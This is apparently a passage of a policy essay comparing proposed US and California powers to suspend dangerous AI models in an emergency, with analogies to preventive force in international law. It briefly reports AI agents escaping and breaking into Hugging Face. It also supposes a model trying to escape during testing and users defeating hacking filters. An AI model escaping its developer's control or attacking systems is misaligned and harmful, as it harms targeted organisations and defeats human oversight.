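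Others concluded that defenders needed more access to powerful AI. Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, wanted all defenders to have powerful models without restrictions. His company had used a Chinese model to investigate the attack because it could not rely on an American one. Daniel Remler, a former US State Department official, also called for wider access to AI for defence. He expected China to have a model comparable to Anthropic's Mythos by early 2027, which would leave American organisations only months to prepare.

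Wider access to unrestricted models would help companies like Hugging Face defend themselves, but it would also help attackers. Giving defenders access first, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, reduces this problem if the company includes the organisations that agents are likely to attack. Those organisations can be hard to predict, and hardly anyone would have expected the first famous target to be Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models.

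## Who should judge that an AI danger is imminent

American AI companies mostly decide for themselves when a model is too dangerous to use or sell. During 2026, members of Congress, California officials and Anthropic all proposed letting a public authority stop a model in an emergency. Most of these proposals require the danger to be imminent, so whether a model is stopped depends heavily on who makes that judgment.

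### What California already requires

Much of the language in these proposals resembles that of California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

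The words "single incident" exclude some large harms. If criminals used a model in ten separate attacks that each did $300 million in damage, the total would be $3 billion, but no single attack would reach the threshold.

Large developers must publish a safety framework and transparency reports and assess catastrophic risks, according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but 24 hours to alert the authorities if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They must also report on catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The law exempts incident reports and these risk reports from the state's public records law, so outsiders may never see them.

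SB 53 does not let the state stop a model. It also counts the theft of a model's weights, or loss of control over a model, as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured. Officials may therefore not hear of a theft until it is too late to act effectively.

### The suspension of June 2026

The federal government had no law designed to stop dangerous models when it intervened against Anthropic. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Mondaq's *AI* (2026) notes that the order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing or advance approval. Ten days later, Anthropic had to halt access to two models, Mythos and Fable.

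The government used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) describes the measure as a directive to halt foreign use of the models. The government feared that users could get around the protections against hacking. It lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day, 19 days after halting it, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block*.

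Export controls were an odd tool for this danger. They can keep a technology away from a foreign army, but they don't stop an American criminal from using a trick that defeats a model's protections. They also don't require a threat to be imminent, so the government did not have to show that an attack was close or say what would count as the end of the danger.

A few days before the suspension, Heath (2026) made a similar complaint about the executive order in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, arguing that the order relied on broad executive discretion and sought to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability. The government can reply that the suspension was short and easy to reverse, and that Congress would have taken far longer to act.

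### The proposed powers

The most detailed proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported in September that Senate leaders have been negotiating a separate draft. Anthropic has been pitching its own bill to members of Congress, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. California's proposal comes from a November report by a state agency and outside experts, and the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists the report's main recommendations.

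| | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act | Senate leaders' draft | California's report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or over 50 deaths or serious injuries, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading control | A "present or impending" risk of harm on the same scale, from a longer list of causes | A model the government considers unsafe; exact test undecided | An imminent catastrophic threat, or a serious risk of losing human control |
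| Evidence | Enough to persuade a judge; exact standard not reported | A preliminary determination at first, then written findings | Undecided | "Compelling" evidence, in one press account |
| Who decides | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | The Secretary of Commerce | Undecided, with a role for federal courts | State officials |
| Review | A judge rules before the suspension | A hearing at the Commerce Department, then a court once the order is final | Companies could go to federal court | A court, after the order takes effect |
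| End | No time limit reported | After 45 days, or 90 for a renewable final order; sooner if the risk passes | Undecided | When the imminent danger has passed |
| Status in early December 2026 | Not law; Anthropic is seeking support in Congress | Not law; sent to House committees in July | Not law; talks stalled in September | Not law; needs legislation |

Anthropic's draft would leave the decision to suspend a model to a judge. Even after finding an imminent risk, the Commerce Department would have to ask the federal district court in Washington, D.C., to order the suspension. No other part of the government could order one.

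Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could issue a provisional order before a hearing, based only on a preliminary determination that the danger was imminent. The Secretary would have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent for that. Webster demanded a similar claim of urgency in the Caroline affair. After the order, the developer could ask for a hearing within ten days, and the Secretary would have to decide within another thirty.

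At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supported the order, but the Secretary or an officer the Secretary chose would run the hearing. Except on constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order until the Secretary issued a final one. A 19-day suspension like the one in June could begin and end without a judge considering whether the danger was real.

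A final order would be harder to justify. The Secretary would have to set out the facts and reasons in writing, and include a technical assessment if the department had published methods for making one. The order would last 90 days, and each renewal would need a new finding based on current facts. A court could then overturn the order if it was arbitrary or unlawful. Violating an order could cost a developer $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

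Under California's proposal, officials could also act before a judge did. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, a developer could ask a court to block an emergency order, but the order would take effect in the meantime. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, so they could not shut a model down if blocking one feature was enough. This resembles Floyd's requirement to compare emergency measures with less harmful alternatives.

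CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes the shutdown power as a response to companies that refuse to contain a system. If the legislature wrote that condition into law, a company could usually avoid a shutdown by cooperating. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, points out that the idea revives parts of a bill Newsom vetoed in 2024.

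### Whether any of them will become law

The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote in December, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). If Congress does not pass the bill before the current term ends in early January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar had no bipartisan agreement by late September. Cruz later said he hoped the two parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*.

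Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on what a final law should contain. Trump may also veto a bill, since he said in September that the government already had adequate powers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will have 56 of the 100 senators and at least 259 members of the House. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so Democrats would need the votes of 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives, even if they all voted to override.

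California may act sooner. Its governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

### A capability nobody has misused

Suppose an evaluator shows that a new model can shut down a regional power grid by itself, which would cause $5 billion in damage. The developer sells access to the public, with filters that block requests for help with hacking. Nobody has misused the model or shown any sign of planning to.

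Under SB 53, California could not stop the developer from selling it. The developer would have to summarise its risk assessment in a public report, but a successful test is not a critical safety incident.

Anthropic's draft covers harm of this size and kind, so the outcome would depend on what "imminent" means. The evaluator has nothing to report if it means that an attack is about to happen, but if it means that the risk is already present because any subscriber could try to defeat the filters tonight, the evaluator has 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which could then go to court. A judge would probably have to decide which meaning applies.

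The FRONTIER Act supports the broader reading, because it defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, this definition requires the risk to be close, but not the harm. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly about contaminated soil in the Kentucky Fried Chicken case.

But if every present risk is imminent, the word "imminent" adds nothing, and judges usually try to avoid such readings. A developer's lawyers would also point out that the same bill elsewhere requires independent evaluators to report whether certain problems threaten an imminent catastrophic risk, which implies that some catastrophic risks are not imminent.

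On either reading, the Secretary would have to show that the risk was material, which depends on more than the model's ability. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that a competent attacker will try to use the model, a one-in-ten chance that the filters will then fail, and an attack would cause $5 billion in damage. The chance of an attack is one in a hundred, and the expected damage is $50 million. If the developer publishes the weights, attackers can remove the filters, so the chance of an attack rises to one in ten and the expected damage to $500 million.

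These invented numbers show why the Secretary might have a much better case for blocking publication of the weights than for ending filtered access. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary block only publication, because an order could restrict particular ways of using or distributing a model. The Secretary would have to issue the order before the developer published the weights.

California officials would face the same question of whether the danger was imminent. They would have an easier case for a shutdown if the model had tried to escape during a test, because a serious risk of losing human control would be a separate ground for one.

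The Senate leaders' draft may suit this example best because it includes a power that doesn't depend on an emergency. The senators have discussed letting the Secretary of Commerce demand proof that a developer is taking reasonable care, and send government auditors to test its products. The Secretary wouldn't need to claim that an attack was close before asking the developer to show that its filters work, though "reasonable" would still have to be defined.

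Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent checks on AI, supports the FRONTIER Act but would add tools of this kind. It wants the government to push companies to fix weaknesses early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". California's report also recommends mandatory standards and testing throughout a model's development. With powers like these, a regulator could require better filters for the grid-hacking model and use its shutdown power only if the company refused.

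A broader definition of "imminent" would still leave a gap, because the FRONTIER Act covers only models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The Act lets officials raise that figure but not lower it. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing, the emergency power would not cover them, however close the danger was.

### Latent threats and the Security Council

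Diplomats and lawyers had a similar argument about war after the invasion of Iraq. In his 2005 report *In Larger Freedom*, UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan accepted that a state may defend itself against an imminent attack. For latent threats, which exist but are not imminent, he thought the decision to use force belonged to the Security Council, which could authorise it even preventively.

Like Bakircioglu, Annan used imminence to determine who may decide whether to use force. Leaving slower threats to the Security Council also allows governments with less to gain from a war to question the evidence.

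If Annan's distinction were applied to AI, an official could act alone in an emergency, but slower dangers would be left to a legislature, a regulator following published rules, or a court. Those bodies would normally handle the grid-hacking model, and they would need the power to do so. If a law covered only imminent dangers, officials would be tempted to call every serious danger imminent.

The weakness of Annan's position is that the Security Council may do nothing, because any of its five permanent members can veto a resolution to protect itself or an ally. Annan also wanted the Council to adopt criteria for authorising force, including the seriousness of the threat and whether other means could stop it. Later that year, a summit of world leaders declined to adopt the criteria and declared that the UN Charter was already sufficient. Congress has been similarly slow to act on AI, although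 unlike the Council, it can override a veto.

### Making those who act early answer for it

*The Preventive Use of Force*, a 2004 article by the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane, proposes a way to allow preventive force while making it harder to abuse. A state would have to make its case to the Security Council before using force and accept an investigation afterwards, in which an impartial body would check whether the facts supported the state's claims.

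If a state used force against a developing threat and its claims about the threat proved wrong, it would face penalties, such as paying compensation. If its claims proved right, the countries that had opposed the action would have to help pay for it. Governments would then have a reason not to exaggerate a threat or dismiss a real one. If the Security Council refused to act, a coalition of democracies could authorise force under the same kind of accountability.

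It is difficult to get powerful states to submit to the penalties, because a country strong enough to invade another can often ignore them. Buchanan and Keohane hoped that a state would accept the terms in advance to win support for its action, but a state that can act without that support has little reason to accept them.

A government might find it easier to bind itself at home, where courts can make it pay. If a suspension cost a developer $50 million a day and lasted 19 days, and the evidence turned out to be unreasonable, the government would owe $950 million. But taxpayers would pay, so the official who signed the order might not be much more careful. The FRONTIER Act includes no compensation for a mistaken emergency order. Instead, it requires a notice to Congress within three days of each order and a summary at least twice a year. In California, the Office of Emergency Services would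 investigate after every shutdown and update its guidance.

Any later review of a decision that an AI danger was imminent should judge the decision by the evidence officials had at the time. Even a sensible policy of early action can produce mostly false alarms, so a government penalized for every false alarm might stop acting early.

After a government suspends an AI model, experts can still test the model and its filters to check whether the weakness that alarmed the government was real, although they could not know whether anyone would have exploited it. Reviewers of a bombing lack even that partial check, because nobody can rerun the enemy's decision to see whether it would have attacked.

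### Speed and abuse

A judge's approval need not take long. American courts can issue temporary orders within a day when someone shows that waiting would cause irreparable harm. If a developer announces that it will publish a model's weights in two weeks, a regulator has time to go to court first.

An escaped agent leaves much less time to act. In the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents broke in a little over 30 hours after escaping. An evaluator with 72 hours to report an imminent danger could meet that deadline and still report too late for an official to stop such an attack. Only the developer is likely to be watching closely enough to stop an agent within hours.

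Governments can require developers to be able to shut down their AI systems. California's report recommends that developers of large systems demonstrate this ability. A House bill would require developers to maintain it and would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026).

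If one official can act quickly and alone, the government could abuse that power by using a safety order to punish a company it dislikes or help a competitor. Anthropic has particular reason to worry, since the Trump administration had banned it from the Pentagon four months before the June suspension. The ban doesn't show that the suspension was a punishment, but an independent judge could have examined the evidence and made the decision easier to trust.

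The official might also refuse to act. Under the FRONTIER Act, evaluators would have to refer an imminent danger to the Secretary of Commerce, but the Secretary would only have to consider the referral. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. If the Secretary thought the warnings were a hoax, the rest of the federal government would need another ground to act.

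This exclusivity might not prevent another suspension like the one in June, either. It applies only if the government acts in substantial part because it considers a catastrophic risk imminent. Officials who described the danger as serious but not imminent could argue that they were still free to use export controls. Whether the restriction applied would then depend on how the government described its reasons, although a developer could sue and ask a court to examine the actual reasons.

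If several authorities could each suspend a model, they would be less likely than a single authority to miss a danger but more likely to stop a harmless model. Suppose the federal government and California would each fail to act on 30% of real emergencies and wrongly suspend 5% of safe models. If their mistakes were independent, both would miss only 9% of emergencies, but at least one would suspend nearly 10% of safe models. Since both would probably rely on the same evaluators, they would tend to miss the same emergencies, and the benefit would be smaller.

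Lawyers disagree about whether states should have such powers. Arnold and Amdur argue in *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here’s the Mistake to Avoid* (2026) that Congress must control a technology so central to national security and foreign relations. Rubenstein thinks, in *The Myth of Inevitability* (2026), that states have an opportunity, and perhaps a moral duty, to protect their citizens unless Congress acts. These positions are compatible as long as Congress does nothing.

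State and federal powers would conflict if Congress passed a law like the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from adding new duties on risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names California's SB 53 as one of the act's targets. The restricted duties do not include emergency shutdowns, so California might be able to keep a shutdown power but lose much of the information it needed to use it. State attorneys general could request some of the federal reports, which would partly replace that information. Courts might also decide that a state shutdown power interfered with the federal one.

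### Companies and the rules that bind them

Anthropic and OpenAI have both offered Congress plans for regulating them. OpenAI published its plan in June 2026, the same week that Sam Altman met congressional leaders. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes OpenAI's idea of "reverse federalism", which would write recent and pending state laws into a national one.

Developers know more than most legislators about how their models work and what evaluators can test, so ignoring them would be a mistake. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's proposal "pretty reasonable" and said it went further than other leading developers had gone, but he considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

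Comparing the two bills helps show where Anthropic's interests may have mattered. Its high threshold for harm is not unusual, since the FRONTIER Act and SB 53 use the same figures. But The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* reported that Anthropic had backed SB 53 before it became law, so the matching figures are not entirely independent. The FRONTIER Act would also prevent other federal agencies from suspending models for the same reason.

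Anthropic's draft differs most in requiring a judge's approval and listing fewer causes. According to press accounts, it would not cover a model that helped someone make a chemical weapon, while the FRONTIER Act could. Requiring a judge's approval would protect Anthropic from another sudden suspension, but it would also protect its competitors and customers. The shorter list is harder to defend, since a chemical attack that kills 60 people is as serious as a biological attack that kills 60.

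The draft would also override some state laws, including parts of California's. In June, Anthropic had written that states should keep full authority to legislate "absent a strong federal law". The two positions are consistent if Anthropic's draft is strong enough to replace what the states would lose. More than a dozen advocacy groups instead wanted the government to set binding standards and leave states free to add stricter ones, according to their letter to Senate leaders, which ARI (2026) published in September.

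Companies could also influence the evaluators who decide whether to raise an alarm. Business Today reports that under Anthropic's draft, developers could pay their evaluators directly as long as the fee did not depend on the result. That rule would stop a company from paying a bonus for a favorable result, but not from switching evaluators the next year. An evaluator that earns $2 million a year from one developer could therefore lose that income by reporting an imminent danger.

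Rif Saurous of METR told California legislators that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies they audit so that those companies will keep working with them. Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would also hire their own evaluators, but the government would license the evaluators and could revoke the licence of one that approved models whose risks were not under control. This would give evaluators a reason to be strict.

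California's report suggests considering a more direct solution, in which state officials assign evaluators to companies. A developer could then no longer choose an evaluator for being lenient or drop one for reporting bad news.
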